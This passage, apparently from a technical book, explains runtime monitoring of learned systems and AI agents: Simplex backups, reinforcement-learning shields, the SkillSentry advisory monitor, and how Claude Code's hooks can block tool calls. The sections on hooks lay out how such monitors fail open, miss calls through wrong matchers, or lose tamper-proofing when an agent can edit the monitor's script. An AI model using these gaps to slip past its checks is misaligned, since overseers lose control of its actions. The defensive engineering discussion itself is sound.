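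Wu and colleagues tested this on the kind of system a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the images. Ordinary code converts disparity to distance, and separate models then detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the disparity model with one that had a lower average error, 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors. For one type of detector, average precision (a standard score out of 100) fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 on pedestrians.

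Car detection got worse because distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so a tiny disparity error causes a large distance error when an object is far away. The new model was more accurate for nearby points and less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars were fairly distant. The pedestrian result had a different cause. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better, but the training data included distant ones whose outlines had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from training, the new disparity model improved detection from 30.53 to 34.20.

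A perfect disparity map raised the car score to 68.06, so better input was worth having. The problem was a partial improvement, measured by an average that misweighted the errors that mattered downstream. A learned monitor is also downstream of the agent it watches. If the shop trains a classifier to catch false replies using examples from its current model, switching to a more truthful model could make the classifier less reliable, because the remaining false replies may look different from those examples.

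### Weak specifications in ordinary software

The contrast with the tax program makes ordinary software look better specified than it is. Kästner and colleagues admit that working programmers almost never see strong formal specifications. Most libraries come with informal descriptions that leave out side effects, running time and much else. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, also cites earlier research showing that developers often need information that the interface description omits.

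Ordinary components can also interfere with each other even when each works as intended. Telephone engineers ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when call forwarding and call waiting could both respond to the same call on a busy line. Kästner and colleagues give a more recent example from blogging software. One plugin replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. A plugin's author can't foresee every other plugin that someone might install. Components can also interfere through their physical surroundings. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window affect each other through the air in the room, so a full specification of the heater would have to include the layout of the house.

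Conventional software has interface problems too, but when two plugins clash, their developers can usually agree on what should have happened and write it down. Sensible people may disagree about the right caption for an image, and even a team that agrees will expect a captioning model to get some images wrong. The team can therefore learn very little from a single wrong caption, whereas a single wrong tax return is enough to show that tax software has a bug.

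People can still state some requirements for learned models. A caption should be short, whatever the picture shows. A car's vision system should recognise obvious traffic lights, and a team can keep a set of images of them and require near-perfect results. Some fairness requirements have exact mathematical definitions. These partial specifications rule out certain failures without defining good behaviour.

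### Remedies from the study of feature interactions

Kästner and colleagues borrow several methods from research on clashes like the one between the telephone features. The simplest is to test the assembled system as well as its parts. Each plugin could come with a test that must pass whatever else is installed, and the weather plugin's test would fail when someone activated the smiling faces. For a learned model, the equivalent is a set of examples on which the whole system must keep doing well.

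Engineers can also look for conflicts before building anything by listing each component's goals and the resources it uses. A list for a smart home would show that the heater and the air conditioning both control the temperature. Kästner and colleagues expect less from this method when the components are learned, because even a weak specification of a learned component is hard to write.

They put more trust in designs that prepare for unknown clashes. One approach is isolation, as in Android, which keeps apps away from each other's files and lets them communicate through channels that the operating system controls. Another is to decide in advance how to settle a conflict, whatever causes it. If the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map each suggest a speed, the car can take the lowest. The shop could likewise run a privacy monitor and a spending monitor and obey the stricter verdict.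 Such rules rely on knowing what is safe in one particular setting. Taking the lowest value makes sense for a car's speed, for example, but would be a poor rule for a thermostat. The rules are therefore consistent with the LSM designers' view that no general method for combining policies is practical.

Wu and colleagues suggest making a model's output more predictable, for example by calibrating its scores so that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, go further in the same direction with what they call symbolic seams. A seam is a checkpoint between components, and it has four parts:

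Seam(φ) = ⟨T_in, T_out, C⁽ᵛ⁾, S_trace⟩

T_in and T_out are the input and output types, C⁽ᵛ⁾ is version v of a set of rules, and S_trace is the format of the seam's record. Given an input and the current rules, the seam produces an output, a status and a record of the decision. This is close to a monitor at a hook. In the paper's example, an office assistant starts workflows that need approval. When the approval rule changes, the company issues a new version of the rules, tests it at the seam, and can restore the old version if something goes wrong. It doesn't have to retrain a model or search through prompts for scattered instructions.

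Schuler and colleagues also hope that seams will limit the effects of replacing a model, as long as the contract at the seam stays the same. They offer a design but no experiments. Wu and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Their new disparity model produced the same type of output as the old one and had a lower average error. It would have passed a seam that checked both, and the pedestrian detector would still have got worse. The types may include statistical properties, but someone has to know which ones matter to the components downstream. Schuler and colleagues claim only that a seam makes the declared interface checkable, and they list contracts for variable outputs as an open problem.

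Seams may also reduce performance. A single model trained end to end can do better because it can use connections that a seam would cut, but it has fewer places to attach a monitor.

### A new model behind the same interface

Kriens and Verbelen recommend semantic versioning, in which a version number has three parts and the first changes only when an update may break existing programs. A program written for version 1.2.3 of a library should therefore work with version 1.8.0 but might not with 2.0.0. Recent measurements suggest that almost any update to a language model would need a new first number.

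Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied what they call negative flips, where the old model answered a question correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right].

Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, always taking the most probable next word so that random sampling could not cause the differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older models solved between 43 and 125 of the problems in the analysis, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved. One model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal switched to the howler monkey in its next version. Larger models with a reasoning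 phase, which Sheng and Lu did not test, may lose solutions at different rates.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the probabilities the model assigns to its words. The best sign depended on the task and the update. Some were useful enough for a trial system that sent risky questions back to the old model, but such a system has to keep the old model running.

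Application developers have reported similar losses. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an enterprise search product whose prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%, and the few failures were enough to stop the company's automated build. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found regressions in systems that judge search results, even where the newer model was better overall. A prompt with a multi-step rubric regressed more than a simpler one, perhaps because a small change at any step can alter the final judgement. If that explanation is right, detailed instructions may make an application more dependent on one version of a model.

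Even the output format can change between model versions. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one version wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python and another wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from one model passed all its tests one day and failed a safety test the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have made an unannounced change, though ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

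*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where the provider allows it, rerunning a test suite after every update, and keeping a few test cases that reveal characteristic behaviour. With these precautions, the shop can detect when its agent has changed, but not whether the rules that the monitor's owner wrote with the old model's behaviour in mind still cover the cases that matter.

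### The same model in a new harness

An agent's behaviour can also change while the model version stays the same. In *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, Xu, Wen and Li (2026) changed the harness but not the model's weights. Their system used failed attempts at training tasks to adjust the harness. The adjusted harness had clearer tool descriptions and added advice on common procedures. It also checked and repaired actions before they ran, and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stopped making progress. The authors then tested the finished harness on new tasks.

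A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, improved from 27.9% to 59.5% on tasks involving households, online shopping, operating systems and databases, and from 36.3% to 71.0% on customer-service tasks. The more capable GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 2.8, 4.4 and 3.4 percentage points on average, and Gemini's score on the operating-system tasks fell slightly. A harness can also make a model perform much worse. When Xu and colleagues ran a rival method for improving harnesses on the small model, its success rate on airline bookings and similar requests fell from 35.0% to 11.7%.

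In their notation, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ from a distribution π(· | τₜ), where τₜ is everything it has received so far, nearly all of it from the harness. No one can say definitely what the model will do without specifying the harness, so a contract for the model alone is ill-defined. A contract would have to cover a particular model version in a particular harness, and it would need to be re-examined if either changed.

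The monitor is also part of that combination. In Xu and colleagues' harness, when the check before each action blocks something, it returns a message that becomes part of the model's next input. Removing this layer reduced accuracy on the airline tasks by 61.7% relative to the full harness. So if the shop installs a monitor that blocks an email and explains why, the monitor changes how the agent behaves afterwards, and the shop's earlier tests without the monitor no longer describe the agent it is using.

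## Monitoring a learned controller with a simple backup

A contract for a learned model goes out of date whenever someone changes the model, the harness or the monitor. Engineers who build aircraft and vehicles can avoid writing one by letting a complicated controller run the system, keeping a much simpler controller ready, and checking only whether the simple one could still take over safely.

Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a system that switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one.

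### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller may be complex and adaptive, and nobody has to prove anything about it. The high-assurance controller must keep the system stable and safe, even if it performs less well. The decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions. It switches to the high-assurance controller when an action may be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

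*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what a patient will do, but the pump has to be safe regardless. The Boeing 777 has complex flight-control software written for that aircraft and a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The complex software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the older design can handle.

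Sha points out that engineers often can't tell whether a command from the complex controller is correct, but they may still be able to work out what state it would lead to and whether the simple controller could handle that state. If the simple controller might not be able to, the decision module rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command, even if the command is incorrect.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable states are a subset of the admissible states, and from any state in that subset the backup can keep the system within it from then on. A car travelling at full speed toward a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one, since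 the backup can't prevent the crash.

Write *R* for the set of recoverable states and *x* for the current state. When the learned controller proposes a command *u*, the decision module applies this rule:

- If every state that could follow from *x* under *u* is in *R*, apply *u*.
- Otherwise, apply the backup's command.

A system that starts in *R* stays in *R*. The decision module passes a command only if it leads to *R*, and the backup's command leads to *R* by the definition of *R*. The argument holds for any *u*, so it covers a trained network, a later version of it, or a random-number generator. The contract describes the physical system, the backup and the decision module, so it does not need the specification of good behaviour that learned components lack.

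The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the learned controller. A delivery van's backup can simply stop the van, even though that delivers no parcels. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex.

### A vehicle approaching an obstacle

Suppose a learned controller drives a vehicle with a top speed of 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. The distance needed to stop from speed *v* at braking rate *a* is

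*v*² / 2*a* = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m.

The vehicle can travel 20 × 0.1 = 2 m before the module's next check, so the module must switch to the backup no later than 42 m from the obstacle. At 43 m, the learned controller can stay in charge because the vehicle will still be at least 41 m away at the next check, and it needs 40 m to stop. At 41.9 m, the vehicle could be only 39.9 m away by the next check, which is too close to stop in time. The 2 m margin comes from a common technique, which shrinks the recoverable region by the fastest rate at which the state can change multiplied by the time between checks.

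The 42 m rule is too cautious for a slow vehicle. At 10 m/s, the braking distance is only 10 m. A module that used the current speed could let the vehicle get much closer, but it would have to allow for how much the learned controller might accelerate the vehicle in the next 0.1 seconds.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 50 m to stop. The module hands over between 40 m and 42 m, as designed, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 8 to 9 m/s, or about 30 km/h. Even at 4.5 m/s², 10% below the assumed deceleration, it needs 44.4 m and hits the obstacle at roughly 5 to 6 m/s. In both cases, the module's log would record a correct handover.

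The engineers could assume 4 m/s² from the start and hand over at 52 m. On a dry road, the backup would then interrupt the learned controller 10 m earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a general limit on Simplex designs, because the switching rule can only be as good as the engineers' knowledge of where the backup can recover.

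*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the guarantee. In the example, half a second without a check uses up 10 m. Sha similarly requires that the backup run on time and that faults in the complex software can't corrupt it. These requirements resemble Anderson's conditions that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always run, but add a deadline.

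Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace the advance proof with checks made while the system runs. Even a neural network can then serve as the backup, but the checks must establish that the system is safe.

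### Shielding an agent while it learns

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trying actions, including bad ones, so a safety mechanism has to work from the first step, before the agent has learned anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to generate such a mechanism automatically from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment.

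The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off 0 to 1 litre per second, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

The method treats safety as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, within the limits of the model, and the controller chooses an action. An algorithm finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the game in those states. These states play the same role as the recoverable states in Simplex, but a computer can find them by searching because the model has a finite number of states. The game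 for the tank, for example, has 602 states.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since filling at 2 litres per second for three seconds could take it from 94 litres to 100. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because once the valve closes, 3 litres could drain before it may open again.

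Engineers can put the shield before or after the agent's choice. Before the choice, the shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's list of options. After the choice, the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, which works even if the agent is already trained and has no information about the shield. But an agent trained with the shield after its choice may keep choosing unsafe actions, so its operator can't safely remove the shield after training. The shop has the same options for its refund tool. The harness can leave the tool out of the model's input, or let the model request a refund and deny the call at a hook.

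Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulation on robots in small grids, a car driving around a block, the water tank and the submarine game *Seaquest*. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in the tank and on the grids. In *Seaquest*, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and had little effect on the score.

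These were small problems, and the shields had good information about them. The grid shields had exact models of the grids, and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a model is the method's main drawback. If the environment does something the model rules out, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the tank's inflow reached 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

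### Learned models, roads and aircraft

Several later projects try to rely less on a known model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's probabilities from samples, then builds a shield for the worst case within the remaining uncertainty. The agent is safe with high confidence rather than certainty, and it earns more reward as samples accumulate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues train a model to estimate whether a whole sequence of steps will finish safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer than checking individual steps, with equal task performance.

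For larger problems, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses neural networks for both the safety check and the fallback. These networks greatly reduced violations during training but came without formal guarantees. The monitor therefore contains a learned component again, but this one is easier to manage than a caption writer. Whether the fallback can recover from a given state has a definite answer within a given simulator, and engineers can look for cases where the network gets it wrong.

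Good task performance is poor evidence that an agent doesn't need a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward in a world with pools of lava but violated the safety rule throughout training. Shielded agents violated it only a few times.

Filters have also worked well in driving simulations. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that an undertrained driving policy hit the road boundaries 29, 26, 9 and 8 times in four scenarios without the filter, and never with it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared filters on unsafe learned policies, and only the filters that relied on a backup manoeuvre prevented every collision. Further tests showed that the other filters failed because they checked only one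 step ahead, not because they approximated the vehicles' shapes roughly. Such a check may detect danger too late for braking to prevent a collision.

In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a learned filter on a full-size car. They told a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor on a dry test track. The filter kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session and changed the driver's commands 84% of the time.

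The filter takes the tyres' friction coefficient as an input, and Sahin and colleagues simulated what happens when that value is wrong. With a true coefficient of 0.92, errors of about 0.10 did no harm, but the car left the corridor in 40% of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too low and in 43% when it was 0.20 too high. On a more slippery surface, with a true coefficient of 0.72, overestimating it by 0.20 caused failures in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for underestimating it by the same amount.

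Overestimating grip is the wet-road error from the braking example. Underestimating it can also cause failures, which is more surprising because assuming weak brakes only makes the vehicle in that example stop early. A car going around a bend also has to steer, and corrections designed for a slippery road can push it out of the corridor on a road with more grip. Engineers therefore can't always ensure safety by assuming the worst. The tests on the real car covered assumed values between 0.80 and 1.00, which had already appeared harmless in simulation.

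The theory has also reached full-size aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their backup is a level 180-degree turn. The system predicts where that turn would take the aircraft and calculates a safety margin *h*, which reaches zero when the aircraft can only just complete the turn safely. It then blends the two sets of commands:

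command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β max(0, *h*)).

Here β is a positive constant that sets how sharply control shifts. The pilot has almost full control when the margin is large, and the backup has full control when the margin reaches zero. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The force on the pilot still exceeded its limit by fractions of a *g*, because the aircraft took a moment to respond to commands.

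The pilot was human, but the proof holds for any supervised controller that meets some mild continuity conditions. The flights therefore mainly tested the backup and the model of the aircraft, which would matter just as much with a learned controller.

### Safe states for files and messages

The shop's agent has no braking distance, so its designers have to define a safe state and a backup action. This is easiest for money. Suppose the shop allows €500 of refunds a day. The state is the amount left, and the backup queues further requests for the owner. The monitor receives each amount before the money moves, so it doesn't need a margin like the vehicle's 2 m.

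For files, a safe state could be one from which the backup can restore a good copy for the shop. This works only while nobody has acted on the changed files. If the warehouse has already shipped parcels using a corrupted address list, restoring the list won't bring them back. Tether's disposable layer avoids this problem because everything inside it stays recoverable until the monitor releases it.

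No backup action is possible once the agent has sent an email. Before that, the shop could hold the draft and send a fixed message saying that a person will reply. Ordinary code can do this whatever the model wrote, and it fits the Simplex idea of a backup that does much less than the main controller. Deciding when to use the backup is difficult because the vehicle's decision module measures a distance, but the shop has no comparable way to measure whether a reply is true.

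Doing nothing can also be unsafe. If the monitor stops the agent after it pays a refund but before it records the payment, the owner may pay the customer again. In Meyer's terms, stopping halfway leaves an invariant broken. A suitable backup would record the payment or reverse it, and the monitor would have to confirm that the backup could do so before allowing the payment. The shop could avoid the problem by using a single tool that both pays and records the refund.

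An agent can also cause harm more quickly than a vehicle. A vehicle 60 m from an obstacle has to pass the 42 m point before it crashes, whereas an agent can delete the only copy of a file with its next command. Checking the state at intervals is therefore of little use. The designers need to limit what a single action can do. A sandbox and tool permissions can provide this limit, as the top speed does for the vehicle.

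In Sha's sorting example, which is closer to office work, a fast, unverified program sorts a list, with a slow, verified program as a backup. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's job. The shop could do the same when its agent matches payments to orders, if ordinary code can check the matches and a slower procedure exists.

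### SkillSentry

SkillSentry, the advisory system by Lu and colleagues, applies the term "runtime assurance" to language-model agents. A language model first converts a written procedure, known as a skill, into a list of steps and records which steps depend on others. It then analyzes successful and failed runs to find which commands complete each step, which are associated with failure, and what advice to give the agent.

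During a task, SkillSentry tracks which steps the agent has completed. At the hook before each action, it handles the request as follows:

- If the action belongs to a step whose prerequisites are complete, it goes ahead.
- If the action belongs to a later step, SkillSentry denies it and explains what is missing.
- If the action matches a past failure, SkillSentry denies it once with a reason, but allows it if the agent tries again.
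- If the action matches nothing on record, it goes ahead without counting as progress.

Another hook stops the agent from finishing until it has completed all the required steps. SkillSentry itself is fail-open.

In one run, an agent analysing economic data tried to adjust for inflation before converting quarterly figures to annual ones. SkillSentry blocked the action and identified the missing step, which the agent then completed. Across four combinations of agent and model, the average success rate rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, the relative gain of 24.1% mentioned earlier. Results also varied less between repeated runs, but the agents used 8.7% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The gains apply to tasks within the agents' abilities, because Lu and colleagues kept only skills that every combination had managed at least once in five attempts. Some tasks remained difficult, such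 as an engineering task on which the weakest model improved from 12.0% to 37.3%.

Guidance developed with one model also worked fairly well with another model in the same agent. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it achieved 94.2% of the success rate of guidance developed for the second model. A shop that replaced its model might therefore keep most of the benefit, although both tests used pairs of models from the same company.

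Like Simplex, SkillSentry watches progress and intervenes only when necessary, but it has no independent backup. After a denial, the same model that made the mistake has to produce a better plan. SkillSentry also tracks commands instead of the state of the world, so if the shop's procedure required the agent to look up an order before refunding it, looking up the wrong order could still count as completing the step. Allowing a suspect action on the second attempt makes sense when past failures are weak evidence and a mistake would only make the task fail. For an action the shop can't reverse, a Simplex design would deny the second attempt too and send the request to the owner's queue.

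## Hooks in a coding agent: Claude Code

A monitor like SkillSentry can act only at the points where an agent's harness calls it. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 such points, or events, in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some occur once per session, at its start or end, and others once per turn, such as when a user submits a prompt or the model finishes responding. PreToolUse runs before nearly every tool call and can block it, and PostToolUse runs after the call if it succeeds.

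The other events include a changed settings file, a switch to another model, and a request for permission. Some let the hook block what is about to happen, but many only notify it of something that has already happened.

The shop could run its email agent on Claude Code, connect its mail server through MCP, and check each email at PreToolUse.

### What the hook receives

Claude Code sends each hook a JSON record. The record sent before a shell command runs contains the session ID, the working folder, the permission mode (which determines how much the agent may do without asking), the tool's name and arguments, and an ID for the call.

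Claude Code prepares some of this data first. It converts the paths in its file tools to absolute paths, so a policy about one folder doesn't have to handle every way of writing its path. For an MCP tool, it adds the source of the server's definition, which Anthropic advises people to base trust on instead of the server's name. Parnas's approach calls for this kind of translation into a stable form.

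The record contains less information about whose authority the agent is acting on. It identifies the prompt that the agent is working on, and another hook can read that prompt when it arrives. But the prompt event also fires for scheduled tasks, reports from background agents and messages from other sessions, and Anthropic documents no field that distinguishes them.

A hook can also read the conversation, because the record gives the location of the transcript file. Claude Code writes that file with a delay, so the latest messages may be missing. A handler that is an ordinary program starts afresh at every call, so if the shop's policy depends on what the agent read earlier, the program has to save that information at one hook and look it up at the next.

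### Five kinds of handler

The code that a hook runs is its handler. Anthropic offers five kinds, each with a default time limit that applies to most events:

| Handler | What it does | Default time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Runs a program on the user's machine | 600 seconds |
| HTTP | Sends the record to a web address | 600 seconds |
| MCP tool | Calls a tool on a connected MCP server | 600 seconds |
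| Prompt | Asks a Claude model one question | 30 seconds |
| Agent | Starts a second agent that can read and search files | 60 seconds |

A command handler can also run in the background, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. It can't stop anything when run this way, so it suits monitors that only record or advise. Advice goes into the model's input, and Anthropic recommends phrasing it as facts because text that looks like a system command may trigger the model's defences against injected instructions.

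### From proposal to denial

Anthropic gives the example of a hook that stops the agent from deleting whole folders. Suppose the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes that folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

1. Claude Code fires the PreToolUse event before it runs the command.
2. It compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher. Both are `Bash`, the name of the shell tool, so it continues.
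3. It checks a narrower condition, `Bash(rm *)`, which selects commands that use `rm`. If the model had proposed `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the handler wouldn't start.
4. It starts the handler, a short script, and passes it the record. The script finds the text `rm -rf` in the command and prints a JSON verdict of `deny` with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the call and gives the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

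If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have finished without printing anything. Claude Code doesn't treat this as approval, so the call still goes to the ordinary permission system, which may ask the user to approve it.

A command handler can also give its decision through its exit code, a number that every program returns when it finishes. Code 0 means success and code 2 blocks the call. With JSON, the handler can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer it so that another program can collect an answer. It can also change the arguments, so the shop's hook could add the owner as a recipient of every email. If several handlers disagree, Claude Code applies the strictest decision, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow.

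An `allow` verdict can skip most permission prompts, but it can't override a permission rule that forbids the call. Claude Code's hooks are therefore mostly restrictive, like those in LSM. A PostToolUse hook can replace the result that the model receives, but it can't undo what the tool did.

### When the handler fails

By default, most of Claude Code's hooks are fail-open. If a handler returns exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, Claude Code shows an error notice and continues with the call, unless the handler has also printed a valid JSON verdict. A mistyped path has the same result, because the handler never runs. A handler that stalls can delay the call for ten minutes, after which the call goes on to the permission system without a verdict.

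HTTP handlers have a similar problem. If a web server tries to refuse a call by returning status 403 ("forbidden"), Claude Code treats this as an error and continues. To block the call, the server has to return a success status and put the denial in the response body.

In version 2.1.295, Anthropic added an `onFailure` setting for command and HTTP handlers. The documentation describes a test in which a hook should run a script before every shell command, but the script is missing. Without the setting, when the user asks the agent to run `ls`, Claude Code reports an error and runs the command. With `onFailure` set to `block`, it refuses to run `ls` and reports that the handler failed.

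The setting also changes the outcome of other failures before a tool call. In the table below, "continues" means the call goes on to the permission system.

| What the command handler does | Default | With `onFailure` set to `block` |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot start | Continues | Blocked |
| Reaches its time limit | Continues | Blocked |
| Returns 1 and prints nothing | Continues | Blocked |
| Returns 1 and prints a valid `allow` verdict | The verdict applies | Blocked |
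| Returns 0 and prints JSON with invalid fields | Continues | Blocked |
| Returns 0 and prints plain text | Continues | Continues |
| Returns 2 | Blocked | Blocked |

The plain-text row matters because a stray line of text before a JSON verdict can make Claude Code read the whole output as plain text and miss a denial, even with the stricter setting.

`onFailure` also can't help if a wrong matcher keeps the handler from running. The shop might write `mcp__mail` to select every tool on its mail server. Claude Code would look for a tool with exactly that name, find none, and never call the handler. The correct pattern is `mcp__mail__.*`. As with a missing hook in Linux, the failure is not visible, so the shop should test the hook with an email it should block.

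The fail-open default makes more sense for the many hooks that format code or send notifications, because a broken formatter is a poor reason to stop an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default applies to monitors. The error notice helps if somebody is watching the session, and Anthropic advises people to look for it when they first run a policy hook, but in an unattended run nobody may see it. If the hook blocked on failure, though, the agent in the missing-script example couldn't run any shell command until somebody repaired the hook.

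Some hook failures block by default. A hook that times out before a requested model switch blocks the switch. In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents into other programs, a PreToolUse callback that times out blocks the tool call. On Windows, a failed command hook can block the call if Git Bash isn't installed. In a later version of the reference, Anthropic adds that Claude Code refuses a tool call when it can't read the answer from an MCP tool checking the call. If the MCP server is disconnected, however, the call continues.

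The opposite problem arises with the event that fires when the model is about to finish. Blocking at that point sends the model back to work, but the model can't repair a hook that won't run, so `onFailure` has no effect on this event. Even when the hook works, Claude Code lets the turn end after eight consecutive blocks, unless the model calls a tool in between.

### Hooks and hard limits

The narrower condition in the deletion example, `Bash(rm *)`, requires Claude Code to interpret a shell command before starting the handler. Claude Code checks each part it can identify in a compound command. If it can't work out what a command will run, it starts the handler anyway, which is sensible because an unnecessary check does little harm. Anthropic still calls the condition "best-effort" and says to use the permission system for a hard allow or deny.

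Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* also describes a hook that stops the file-editing tools from changing protected files. The guide warns that the agent can still change those files by other means, and recommends permission rules for some of those means and a sandbox to limit what commands can write.

A PreToolUse hook may also miss a file read. When a user mentions a file with @ in a prompt, Claude Code normally inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so the hook doesn't run. A permission rule against reading the file still applies.

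### Who controls the hooks

Hooks in a user's settings apply to all of that user's projects, and hooks in a project's settings apply to everyone who works on it. An administrator can define hooks for a whole organisation in managed settings. Plugins and skills can also include hooks.

Claude Code merges these hooks, so a project can add to the administrator's hooks but can't remove them. The setting `disableAllHooks` switches off hooks, but only the administrator can use it to switch off managed ones. The administrator can also set `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins. So if the shop's owner is the administrator, a programmer can't disable the owner's email check by changing the project's settings.

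A project can override a user's decision to disable all hooks, because project settings take precedence over user settings. The user can still disable all hooks except managed ones for a single run with a command-line option.

A hook can also run when a configuration file changes and stop the change from taking effect in the current session. It can't block changes to the administrator's policy. Claude Code records a blocked change only in its debug log and doesn't notify the user or the model.

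These measures protect the list of hooks, but the shop also has to protect the programs the hooks run. Managed settings alone don't prevent changes to a script stored elsewhere on the machine. If the agent can write to the folder containing the monitor's script, the monitor doesn't meet Anderson's tamper-proof condition.

Command handlers run with the user's full permissions, so they require a good deal of trust, as an LSM module does. In an interactive session, Claude Code runs no hooks from settings files until the user has trusted the folder. In a non-interactive session, it treats the folder as trusted, so hooks in a stranger's project can run on the user's machine. Anthropic tells users to review the project's settings first or disable hooks for that run.

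### What changes between versions

Anthropic's customers write their own handlers, so the company has more reason than LSM's developers to preserve old formats, and it has kept some of them. PreToolUse hooks once returned `approve` or `block` in a different part of the record. Claude Code still accepts these deprecated values and translates them into `allow` and `deny`. It also still passes the permission mode that users now see as "Manual" to hooks as `default`, so that existing scripts keep working.

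Other changes affect what a monitor can see. From version 2.1.271, some helper agents deliver their reports through a separate tool, so the fields where a hook used to find the report may contain a closing remark or a short note instead. A monitor that reads those fields may receive valid text but miss the report. From version 2.1.314, hooks for the shell tool also run before commands from a second tool that can start shell commands. The shop's programmer may need to rewrite a policy even though the tool calls look the same.

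From version 2.1.105 until a fix in 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored one documented form of `block` when an MCP server asked the user for information. Even a correct verdict from a handler that relied on this form would have had no effect.

The common fields in the hook's record don't include a version number for Claude Code or for the format, so a handler can't tell from them alone which rules apply. After each upgrade, the shop can repeat a few tests, including one with the handler missing.

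### Identifying the model

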